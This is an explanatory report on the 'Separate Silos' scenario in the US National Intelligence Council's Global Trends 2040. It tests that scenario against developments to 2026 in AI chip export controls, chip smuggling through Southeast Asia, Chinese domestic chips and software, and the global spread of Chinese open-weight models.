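# The "Separate Silos" scenario in Global Trends 2040, and how far technology has split into blocs since 2021

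## What the scenario says and how it was made

"Separate Silos" is one of five scenarios for 2040 that the US National Intelligence Council published in the spring of 2021. In it, globalization breaks down and the world divides into several blocs whose members trade, share technology and seek security mainly with one another. Countries redirect their supply chains, and most governments put their national networks behind firewalls. The council meant the scenario as an illustration of what could happen and attached no probability to it. Five years later, it is especially relevant to technology policy. The United States now restricts which advanced chips China can buy and leads a coalition called Pax Silica, while China leads the World AI Cooperation Organization.

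### The Global Trends series

The National Intelligence Council produces analysis on behalf of all the US intelligence agencies and draws much of its staff from them. The Nation's *Delusions of the US Intelligence Apparatus* reports that the council calls itself the intelligence community's "center for long-term strategic analysis". Most of its work is secret. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) describes a typical product as a classified assessment for policymakers, ranging from one page on an urgent question to a months-long study of an adversary's nuclear capabilities. Global Trends, by contrast, was a public report on the next two decades. The council issued it every four years from 1997, early in each presidential term, and an office within the council, the Strategic Futures Group, wrote it.

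Gregory Treverton chaired the council in the second Obama administration and oversaw the 2017 edition. Treverton (2021) wrote in *Global Trends* that secret information hardly helps an analyst look more than a year or so ahead, so the work consists largely of asking people. For the 2017 edition, the team reached more than two thousand people and visited over thirty countries. Treverton was also glad that the report was unclassified, because officials would never have opened a long secret paper about the distant future but would ask about one in the news.

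The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* (2021), subtitled "A More Contested World", is the seventh edition of the report. A columnist for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called it "a harrowing read" in *The U.S. Intelligence Community’s Harrowing Take on Our Possible Futures* (2021). The National Intelligence Council's *Foreword* describes the Strategic Futures Group's method, which begins with structural forces in demographics, the environment, economics and technology. The group chose these areas because they matter almost everywhere and have data that allow projections with reasonable confidence, such as a world population of 9.2 billion in 2040. It then examined "emerging dynamics", or how those forces interact with the behavior of societies, states and the international system. These are less certain because human choices are harder to project than birth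 rates. The scenarios come last and are the least certain part of the analysis.

Three questions shaped the scenarios in Global Trends 2040: how severe the coming global challenges will be, how states and other actors will engage with the world, and what states will put first. In Separate Silos, the answers appear to be that the challenges are severe, engagement shrinks to one's own bloc, and states put self-sufficiency and defense first.

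The National Intelligence Council's *Charting the Future Amid Uncertainty* describes five scenarios. Three assume that challenges worsen gradually and that the US-China rivalry defines most of world politics. The United States leads a democratic revival in "Renaissance of Democracies", China comes out ahead of a troubled West in "A World Adrift", and both countries prosper as rivals in "Competitive Coexistence". The other two, "Separate Silos" and "Tragedy and Mobilization", begin with severe shocks. In "Tragedy and Mobilization", a global food catastrophe pushes the EU and China to lead a worldwide effort on climate and poverty. The Strategic Futures Group wrote that the scenarios "are not intended to be predictions", and that the report represents neither US policy nor the coordinated view of the intelligence agencies.

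### From trade barriers to blocs

The National Intelligence Council's *Scenario 4*, the text of Separate Silos, has fewer than a thousand words and is written as a history from 2040. It starts with governments under pressure from heated trade disputes, health and terrorist threats that cross borders, and decades of job losses caused partly by globalization. By the early 2030s, states respond with barriers and trade restrictions to conserve resources, protect their citizens and preserve domestic industries.

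Many economists in the scenario had thought that supply chains were too entangled for decoupling, the deliberate reduction of trade, investment or technology links between economies. Governments go ahead despite "extraordinary costs" because they give more weight to security concerns and disputes over governance.

In the scenario, states with a large home market or sizeable neighbors manage to redirect their economies, but many developing countries lose access to both imports and export markets. The resulting stagnation spreads insecurity across Africa, the Middle East and South Asia. People there fall back on ethnic and religious loyalties, and some states fragment. Migrants set out for richer countries, most of which turn them away.

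In the scenario, closed borders lead to closed networks. As physical barriers go up, people depend more on digital commerce and communication, and repeated data breaches alarm governments. States that already have strong controls, like China and Iran, reinforce them. Then states that once argued for an open internet build protected networks, partly for security and partly to keep out ideas they dislike. By the end, only the United States and a few close allies still have "the semblance of an open Internet".

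In the scenario, blocs form around the United States, China, the EU, Russia and India only after countries have raised barriers one by one and the old trade and financial connections have broken. Smaller states join for protection, to pool resources and to save some economic efficiency, and those that cannot join are cut off. The blocs are therefore an attempt to salvage something from the breakdown. Observers can check whether events follow this order or whether allies first build a coalition and then put up barriers around it.

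In the scenario, separation causes massive financial losses for countries and companies, consumer prices rise dramatically, and once-lucrative sectors such as tourism decline. But the surviving economies are less vulnerable to supply disruptions. Large countries with abundant resources and defensible borders, such as the United States and Canada, adapt better than most.

Innovation "atrophies" because countries can no longer attract foreign talent or sustain research across borders. Rich states start to compensate by spending more on education at home. Governments of all kinds increase surveillance and mix democratic with authoritarian methods. The larger militaries avoid fighting one another directly, but rival blocs fight smaller wars over scarce resources. Nuclear weapons spread as states with powerful neighbors conclude that only their own nuclear weapons will guarantee their security.

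### What the text leaves out

Separate Silos contains little about technology, and its blocs do not divide over AI. It doesn't mention semiconductors or separate AI ecosystems. AI appears once, in a list with energy technologies and additive manufacturing (3D printing), as something that helped some states adapt and make the blocs "economically viable". The scenario doesn't explain how, but a likely mechanism appears in the report's economics chapter. Digital technologies and additive manufacturing reduce the advantage of huge factories and cheap labor, so companies can produce closer to their customers.

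That role assumes that a bloc can get AI. An AI service depends on the layers of the AI stack: chipmaking equipment, chips, the software that runs on them, data centers, models and applications. The lower layers supply compute, the processing power that developers need to train and run models. If no single bloc can produce all of these layers, separation harms the technology that is supposed to hold the blocs together. The council did not discuss this possibility in the scenario.

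The vocabulary of technology blocs comes from later writing. Bhandari (2023), in *The Geopolitics of the Semiconductor Industry and India's Place in It*, asked where India would fit in "a world with distinct tech blocs". That same year, the Hoover Institution published Mary Kay Magistad's description of a scenario exercise on semiconductors. More than two dozen experts listed over two hundred forces that could shape the next decade, and a subgroup cut the list to two: whether the world economy becomes more integrated or splits into blocs, and whether the United States keeps its lead in technology, particularly semiconductors. The Digital Cooperation Organization's *Emergence of Competing Technology Blocs* defines blocs in terms of compatibility. Countries and companies align around shared standards and rules, so systems work together better within a bloc and often worse between blocs. These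 are reasonable extensions of Separate Silos, but they are not the council's own ideas.

In Separate Silos, the US-China rivalry is also "less central" than in the council's three gradual scenarios, and both governments are busy with larger threats. If the world split because Washington and Beijing competed over AI, the result would resemble Separate Silos, but the cause would be different.

Other chapters of Global Trends 2040 match the events of the 2020s more closely than the scenario does, and they describe a milder outcome. The National Intelligence Council expected globalization to "endure but transform" as production networks shift and diversify. It also expected the trading system to fragment further, and noted that governments had introduced over 200 percent more restrictive trade measures between 2008 and 2018 than in the decade before. Among the reasons it gave why some governments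 might restrict trade more, one that still looks correct is their belief that whoever is first in a technology such as AI keeps the advantage. The chapter on international politics adds that a state that controls key points in supply chains, finance and data flows can deny rivals access, but risks a backlash that weakens this power over time.

The same chapter mentions "more balkanized systems" in some regions and rival blocs at the World Trade Organization. Yet the National Intelligence Council doubted that the US-China rivalry would resemble the Cold War, since more actors can now shape outcomes and the two economies depend on each other. It thought Beijing would probably try to keep important links to Western-led networks, above all in finance and manufacturing. The council's *Technology* chapter likewise describes both a race for technological dominance tied to the rivalry and complex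 supply chains that make it harder for any one nation to gain leverage from technology alone.

### The closest rival description

Of the other scenarios, Competitive Coexistence is the easiest to confuse with a world splitting into blocs. The National Intelligence Council's *Scenario 3* opens with a slow recovery from COVID-19 and a long US-China trade war. By the late 2020s, voters in rich countries are frustrated with weak growth, and their governments return to market-driven policies. At a meeting in Canada in 2031, the G7 endorses freer trade and investment. China keeps its state-directed system but also wants growth, and in the 2030s it and the United States agree to protect their most vital common economic interests.

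China and the United States remain rivals, and each leads a "community of common values", one built on state direction and surveillance, the other on private enterprise and open information. The two camps compete for markets, resources and technological leadership, and spy on each other's companies. Large corporations manage much of the trade and information that still flows between them. Because both sides need the trade, the risk of a major war is low.

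In Competitive Coexistence, the two governments come back together because they want relief from "the tight trade and investment restrictions of the 2020s", so harsh restrictions in this decade cannot on their own show that the world is heading for Separate Silos.

In June 2021, two months after the report came out, Treverton named Competitive Coexistence as the scenario "closest to my bet". His version was looser than the council's. He imagined "clubs" with fluid membership around the United States and China, with many countries hedging and economic ties across the clubs continuing, though sometimes under dispute. He gave no odds, but his version is specific enough to compare with events. He also complained that the report's real horizon was nearer five to ten years than twenty, and that it lacked "wild cards", unlikely but high-impact events such as a use of nuclear weapons or a sudden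 collapse of Russia.

It is still unclear which of these scenarios best describes where the world is heading. Brands (2026), in *Three Scenarios for a Post-Trump World*, considered a bipolar world split between Washington and Beijing, a system of several regional empires, and anarchy. The first resembles a harsher form of Competitive Coexistence, and the second partly resembles Separate Silos.

### The successor report

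The council would normally have revisited its scenarios in 2025, and it had drafted a new report. On August 20, its parent office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), announced large staff cuts. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported that the director's letter to employees singled out the Strategic Futures Group. ODNI abolished the group and dropped the report.

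ODNI's *Fact Sheet* gives the office's reasons. It says that the group had neglected its purpose and that members of a "deep state" had used it to push a partisan agenda. It also says that the staff of the director, Tulsi Gabbard, reviewed the draft and found that it broke professional standards of analysis to promote an agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". The office cited no specific error in the draft, which makes the charge hard to assess from outside.

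Critics rejected it. *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, an essay in The National Interest, replied that hardly any intelligence product is further removed from current policy disputes, since Global Trends looks decades ahead and identifies problems without proposing solutions. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the series had ever had a political agenda, according to SAN's *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. In *US Intelligence Community’s 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Ignores Climate Change*, Sikorsky (2026) warned again, as she had in an earlier co-written article, that a government that destroys its ability to analyze future trends, including AI, puts national security at risk.

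Lawfare's *Executive Branch Intelligence* notes that Gabbard has since resigned, but reviving the series would take time, because each edition needs months of work before a new administration arrives. The intelligence agencies' main public survey of threats, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), deals primarily with the next year. The 2021 scenarios are therefore the last in the series, and any check of them against events has to come from outside the council.

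### How to test a story without a probability

Separate Silos has no probability attached, so it can't be scored the way a forecast can. A forecast gives the probability that something will happen by a certain date. Suppose an analyst gives a 70 percent chance that US-China trade will fall below a certain level by 2030. In 2030 anyone can score this, for instance by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if trade fell that far and 0 if it did not. The penalty is 0.09 in the first case and 0.49 in the second, and a lower average over many forecasts indicates better judgment. The Council on Foreign Relations took a different approach in July 2026. For *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, it asked foreign policy experts for predictions about 2035 and plotted their answers across four possible worlds.

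A detailed story is also less likely to come true than it feels. If five steps each had a 70 percent chance and were independent, all five would happen only about 17 percent of the time. Steps in a causal chain depend on one another, so the real figure may well be higher, but it cannot exceed the chance of the least likely step. Almost any scenario would therefore fail if the test were whether it came true in full, and the same applies to Separate Silos.

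It is fairer to test the scenario step by step. Observers can ask whether each step has occurred, whether it came in the expected order, and whether it had the cause the council described. They can also measure how far an observation favors Separate Silos over a rival scenario, such as Competitive Coexistence, by dividing its probability under the first by its probability under the second. For tight US-China trade restrictions in the 2020s, this ratio is close to one, since both scenarios include a period of trade conflict. It would be far higher if the EU cut itself off from American technology, because only Separate Silos puts the EU at the center of its own bloc.

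The council placed the scenario's decisive barriers in the early 2030s, so the absence of finished blocs in 2026 is only weak evidence against it. Barriers that have already appeared may mean either that events are moving faster than the scenario described or that something else is causing the split. Even so, five of the scenario's claims are concrete enough to check.

| Claim in Separate Silos | What would support it | What Competitive Coexistence has instead |
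|---|---|---|
| Countries redirect supply chains | Trade between rival blocs falls while trade inside them grows | US-China trade recovers in the 2030s |
| Networks close | States that once backed an open internet build closed national networks | One camp keeps information flowing openly, the other controls it |
| Several blocs form | Distinct groups around the United States, China, the EU, Russia and India | Two rival communities, around Washington and Beijing |
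| Innovation weakens | Talent and research stop crossing borders, and technical progress slows | Innovation continues alongside trade |
| Costs are heavy, and poor states bear the most | Consumer prices jump, and poor exporters lose their markets | Growth revives, though many young people in poor countries gain little |

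## How export controls are dividing the supply of AI chips

AI chips are a good test of the first claim in Separate Silos, that countries redirect their supply chains. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and direct sales have almost stopped. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, earned about 2 percent of its data center revenue from licensed sales to China in the quarter to October 2026. But Chinese companies kept using Nvidia chips by renting them in Southeast Asia or buying them through intermediaries. For four years the controls moved much of the trade to these indirect routes, which the latest US rule is meant to close.

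### Why a few companies can cut off supply

Export controls require a government license to send certain goods, software or technology to certain countries or users. They achieve little for most products, because buyers find another seller, but they work better on advanced AI chips because a handful of companies control three of the steps in making them. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most leading-edge logic chips, well ahead of Samsung and Intel. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies AI processors with data at the speed they need.

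Most of these companies are not American. US law applies to them through the foreign direct product rule. The rule can cover a foreign-made chip if the chip itself, or essential equipment in the plant that made it, is the direct product of certain US software or technology. Nearly every advanced chip plant relies on American design software and American machines.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, applies two tests to foreign-made AI chips. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* sets out a product scope and a destination scope, and an item must meet both to fall under US controls. Suppose a Chinese company designs a powerful AI chip and asks TSMC to make it in Taiwan. The chip never enters the United States, but TSMC uses American tools, the chip is powerful enough to meet the product scope, and its destination meets the destination scope.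 TSMC therefore needs a US license, and if it ships without one, it risks losing the tools its factories depend on.

### Four years of rules and reversals

The first rule, in October 2022, restricted advanced chips and the equipment for making them, according to a later BIS notice in the Federal Register. Whether a chip was restricted depended on both its computing speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia kept the computing speed, slowed the links, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

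In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the link test and adopted total processing performance (TPP), a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The new rule required a license for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and a further test of performance per area of silicon covered smaller chips that buyers could combine. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had a TPP of about 2,400 but fast memory. In December 2024 BIS added controls further up the supply chain, on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, and issued new foreign direct product rules.

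The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days. The rule would have created a worldwide licensing system with three tiers: close allies, arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia, and a middle tier of everyone else. Countries in that tier would have received a quota of 790 million TPP (total processing performance). The law firm Perkins Coie equated this with roughly 50,000 high-end chips in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. (That is 15,800 TPP per chip, the figure for an H100.) Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

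Policy on direct sales to China changed just as often. In April 2025 the US government required a license for the H20, which Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) describes as a bargaining chip in the tariff dispute. That summer it agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, if the government received 25 percent.

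The formal terms followed in January 2026, when BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse such applications and began considering them case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips within these limits. Under the terms published in the Federal Register (2026), sellers had to certify that American customers had enough supply and that the sales would not take factory capacity from them. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the seller shipped to American customers, and Chinese buyers had to screen remote users.

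These permissions led to few sales. In mid-July 2026, according to Caixin, the Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler disclosed that H200 deliveries to China had begun, but in very limited numbers. In the quarter to October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data center products there, a little over 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue it reported. China's share had been 20 to 25 percent before the controls. On November 17, Colette Kress, the chief financial officer and then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia would ship no more of these products to China. Nvidia assumes no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centers in its outlook for the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

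### The rule of November 2026

BIS filed its newest rule, on remote access to supercomputing, on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. Chinese companies had been able to rent the chips they could not buy. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A data center in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a company in Beijing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that giant Malaysian data centers had become a key source of compute for China's leading AI companies. Parekh argues that the US government had chosen this system for good reasons.

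The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to any overseas data center if the sender knows the center will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The bureau reviews applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. The rule also covers data centers that take on Chinese customers after buying their chips. Centers that already had such customers have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license.

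The rule regulates the supply of chips according to what the data center will do with them. This is narrower than making remote access itself an export, which is how some reports describe the rule. Wiley concludes that BIS has greatly reduced the old exemption for cloud computing without fully overturning it. At least one route remains open because a sale within the United States is not an export. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies may legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

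"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, at one data center or across several that operate as a unit, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Dividing this by the TPP of one H100 gives the number of chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

The same calculation for other chips, with their approximate specifications, shows how the November threshold compares with the January limits on direct sales.

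| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within the January 2026 limits? | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes | 760 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes | 760 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No | 333 |

This is a low threshold for an AI developer. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so the cluster had a total of about 32 million TPP, or 2.7 times the threshold. Leading developers have since moved to clusters many times larger. A company training a frontier model could not stay below the threshold, though a university group or a small company could.

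The second part of the rule requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS chose these countries because it sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there will go on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, though exporters must report the shipments, monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS also warned that it may penalize countries that tolerate evasion, for instance with import restrictions.

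Two companies with neighboring data centers in Malaysia can face different rules because one is American and the other is not. The barriers in Separate Silos follow national borders, but under the chip export controls the nationality of a data center's owner and customers matters as much as its location.

Factories must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. The BIS rule also removes some of the ways to show this when the chip's designer comes from a country to which exports of these chips require a license.

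BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on the trained parameters of AI models. Morrison Foerster calls this a major development but notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. All five newly restricted countries were in the middle tier of the Diffusion Rule, so they again face a smaller version of that system, without quotas.

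Congress may go further. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over remote access. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) says that this bill or a similar one is likely to advance. Nanos and colleagues also expect action on MATCH, a bill on chipmaking equipment.

### How many chips reached China anyway

SemiAnalysis, the chip research firm that published both articles, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. That would be on the order of a million H100s, or fewer of the newer chips, which each use more electricity. The estimate comes from the firm's own model of chip production and destinations, which outsiders can't check.

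Its evidence from public trade statistics is easier to assess. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China. Most trade statistics have such gaps. This one arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was first sent, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears as trade between the two only in China's figures. Many of these servers are ordinary and need no license. But in 2026 the shipments through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far too much for ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the AI hardware visible in these statistics is worth at least about $11 billion for 2026, several times what Nvidia sold to China under license in its latest quarter.

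It seems clear that large numbers of AI servers reached China through other countries, even if the 1.5-gigawatt figure is wrong. The November rule has already disrupted this trade. According to press reports that Nanos and colleagues cite, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused loans for related data centers. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. Some of that business may return if BIS grants licenses.

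### China's controls and its own chips

China has its own chokepoint because it refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets in motors, weapons and chipmaking machines. In April 2025 Beijing began requiring export licenses for seven of them and for magnets that contain them. In October it announced broader rules, modeled on the foreign direct product rule, that would have required foreign companies to get China's permission to export goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. China temporarily suspended the October rules under a truce with Washington but kept the April licensing requirement.

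Beijing has also discouraged Chinese companies from buying chips that Washington was willing to let them have. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. In September, according to press reports, it told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. US chip sales to China are therefore low partly because of Beijing's own decisions, which fits Separate Silos better than US controls alone would.

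The alternative is domestic chips, mainly Huawei's Ascend series. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, Chinese factories use older equipment and expose each layer several times, which raises costs and the share of defective chips. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's Ascend 950, planned for 2026, would have a TPP of about 8,000, half that of Nvidia's H200 and less than a quarter of the B200's. Nvidia has already begun shipping the next generation, Vera Rubin. Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by linking many more of them together, but this uses more electricity and requires more chips from factories that already struggle to supply enough.

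### Whether the controls work

Supporters of the controls can point to a real shortage of compute. In July 2026 Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, paused new subscriptions to Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its compute, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). It was also seeking more of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips for a much larger successor, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026). Money doesn't seem to be the obstacle. In *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026), a journalist who covers the industry from Hong Kong discusses why DeepSeek and Moonshot now have more money than compute to spend it on.

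The most specific prediction comes from unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). They say Moonshot, which usually leaves six months between major releases, expects the gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. That is close to a worst case, since BIS can grant licenses and Moonshot may find other suppliers. No delayed release has yet confirmed the prediction.

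*Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 approached the performance of leading American systems with comparatively limited compute. It also reports allegations that Moonshot used export-controlled Nvidia hardware and improperly extracted capabilities from American models. If the allegations are true, K3 is stronger evidence of gaps in enforcement than of Chinese developers' ability to manage without American chips.

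Opponents argue that the controls speed up China's self-sufficiency, because they give domestic chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. This is plausible, and Huawei has benefited. It is harder to tell how much the controls added, because China was already subsidizing its chip industry heavily before 2022, and its own pressure on buyers has the same effect as an American ban. Domestic chips also seem not to have been good or plentiful enough in 2026, since Moonshot was still looking for Nvidia's Blackwell chips and other Chinese companies were paying for expensive servers that came through Malaysia.

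Both sides could be right, because the controls could set Chinese developers back a year or two now and still leave China with a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. The evidence for the near-term delay is better, mainly because the shortage is already visible. Whether the controls are worthwhile depends largely on how much a lead in the next few years matters, and the two sides also disagree about that.

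### A different reason for the barriers

The barriers in Separate Silos mainly protect a country's own people and industries, whereas the US chip rules target a rival's military and AI capability. BIS justified the November rule on the grounds that advanced AI could help rivals develop weapons of mass destruction, conduct cyberattacks and spread disinformation. It exempted the recommendation systems used by online shops and social media because it saw no comparable threat in them. A government trying to protect American companies from Chinese competition would have little reason to exempt those systems.

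The motives partly overlap. The January terms give American buyers first access to scarce chips, much as governments in the scenario conserve resources, and China's preference for its own chips protects a domestic industry. But controls meant to limit a rival's AI capability are likely to last longer than barriers that protect jobs. Governments can lower tariffs when the economy recovers, as they do in Competitive Coexistence, but stronger growth would not reduce the military value of AI. As models become more capable, Washington will probably see more reason to keep the chips from China.

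## Which layers of AI technology have split and which are still shared

The software, models and research that depend on AI chips have split less than the chips have. Chinese developers are building their own chip software, and the leading American companies do not offer their models in China. But anyone can download the strongest Chinese open-weight models, and American data centers run them for customers around the world. These layers are a test of the claims in Separate Silos that networks close and innovation weakens.

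| Layer | Who can cut access | What has separated | What still crosses borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip software | Nvidia and Huawei, each for its own chips | China has a second set of tools for Huawei's chips | Programming frameworks and most model code |
| Closed models | Developers and governments | American services are unavailable in China | Use in most other countries |
| Open-weight models | Nobody, once others have copies | Very little | Chinese models on American chips |
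| Research | Governments and employers | More top researchers stay in their home countries | Papers, code and many researchers |
| Information networks | National governments | China and Russia block many foreign services | Most traffic between other countries |

### CUDA and CANN

Developers usually write a model as a series of operations, such as multiplying two matrices, in a framework like PyTorch. The chip needs a kernel for each operation, which is a small program tuned to that type of chip. Nvidia's CUDA platform provides kernels, tools for writing new ones and libraries that let many chips work together. CUDA is free but runs only on Nvidia chips, so a government that cuts off the chips also cuts off CUDA. Huawei's equivalent platform for its Ascend chips is CANN.

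A model's weights are numbers that can be used on either Nvidia or Huawei chips, but its kernels, the low-level programs that carry out its calculations, have to be written for each type of chip. New models often rely on unusual operations whose kernels were first written for Nvidia. Engineers then have to rewrite those kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips and check that the results are still correct.

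*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes this work for two applications of DeepSeek's V4-Flash on a server with 16 Ascend chips. Huawei's version of a popular program for running models needed twelve changes to its source code. Some faults caused crashes. A more dangerous one appeared when the model ran across two groups of chips. The software merged data that should have stayed separate, and the model kept producing wrong output without any error message. Yu also had to turn off several features that increase speed. One application eventually matched or beat its reference scores on two standard tests, so the move was possible, but it took engineering time and reduced speed.

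*Intern Lumina U2* (2026), a model that interprets and generates images, was trained and is served entirely on Ascend chips. A compatibility library redirected its CUDA calls automatically, but the team still had to rebuild two important parts of the code.

These costs are falling because DeepSeek shares its work. In September 2026 it published Ascend support for six software tools, and Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2027 or 2028. On December 1 it released DeepInfer, the program it uses to serve models on Ascend, according to an article in China's state-run Global Times (Chu, 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*). AI can also do some of the conversion. *TrainBridge* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that optimize training code after a move from Nvidia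 to Ascend. If such tools work well, they will make two separate sets of software cheaper to maintain and a split easier to sustain.

### Which Chinese models use Chinese chips

Chinese chips are much better at running finished models than at training new ones. Training requires more raw computation, and thousands of chips have to exchange results continuously. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that it takes three to five Ascend chips to match one of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips when running a model, and eight to ten when training a frontier model.

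The clearest case of large-scale training on Chinese chips is LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan. The company disclosed that it had trained the model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token, or piece of text. A standard approximation multiplies the active parameters by the number of training tokens, here 35 trillion, and by six:

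6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the cluster would have needed about 33 days for this, and they consider Meituan's account technically feasible. LongCat performs well below the leading models, roughly on par with Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. If Meituan's account is accurate, China can complete a very large training run without Nvidia, though less efficiently and without producing a frontier model.

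The evidence on whether DeepSeek has split from American chips is mixed. DeepSeek gave early access to V4 to Chinese chipmakers but not American ones, and Huawei's chips now serve the model. Pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, may still depend on American chips. An unnamed senior US official said that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia's most advanced chips. Huawei chips can handle at least the later stage, post-training, in which a developer refines the model for particular tasks. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in major leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reports that a team including Huawei post-trained all of V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters on at least 1,000 Ascend chips. V5 will be a harder test of Huawei's chips, since DeepSeek reportedly plans to use the Ascend 950 as its main training hardware for that model,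 according to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*.

There is little public information about how common this is. In May 2026, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, examined the training hardware of its 4,000 most-downloaded models. Zhipu was the only notable developer it found that had disclosed training on Ascend chips. Others may use them without disclosing it.

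### Why open-weight models spread

People use a closed model by sending questions to the developer's servers, and the developer can refuse to answer. An open-weight model is a set of files. Someone who has downloaded them can copy, modify and run them without an internet connection, so the developer cannot cut off access. The developer can change the license for its next model, and a government can order websites to take the files down, but neither step deletes existing copies. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints.

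Since 2025 the strongest open-weight models have come from China, according to the Atlantic Council. Takshashila's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) lists several motives, including gaining prestige, putting pressure on American labs' revenue and, in the long term, selling Chinese cloud services. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping presented open-source AI as a "historic opportunity" for other countries.

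Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models have passed 700 million worldwide and that developers have built more than 180,000 models from them. Those figures include China, and one user or automated program can download the same model many times. Paid use is a better measure of adoption. OpenRouter, an American service that passes developers' requests to many models, sent about 1.1 trillion tokens a day to DeepSeek's three leading models in mid-2026, according to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham.

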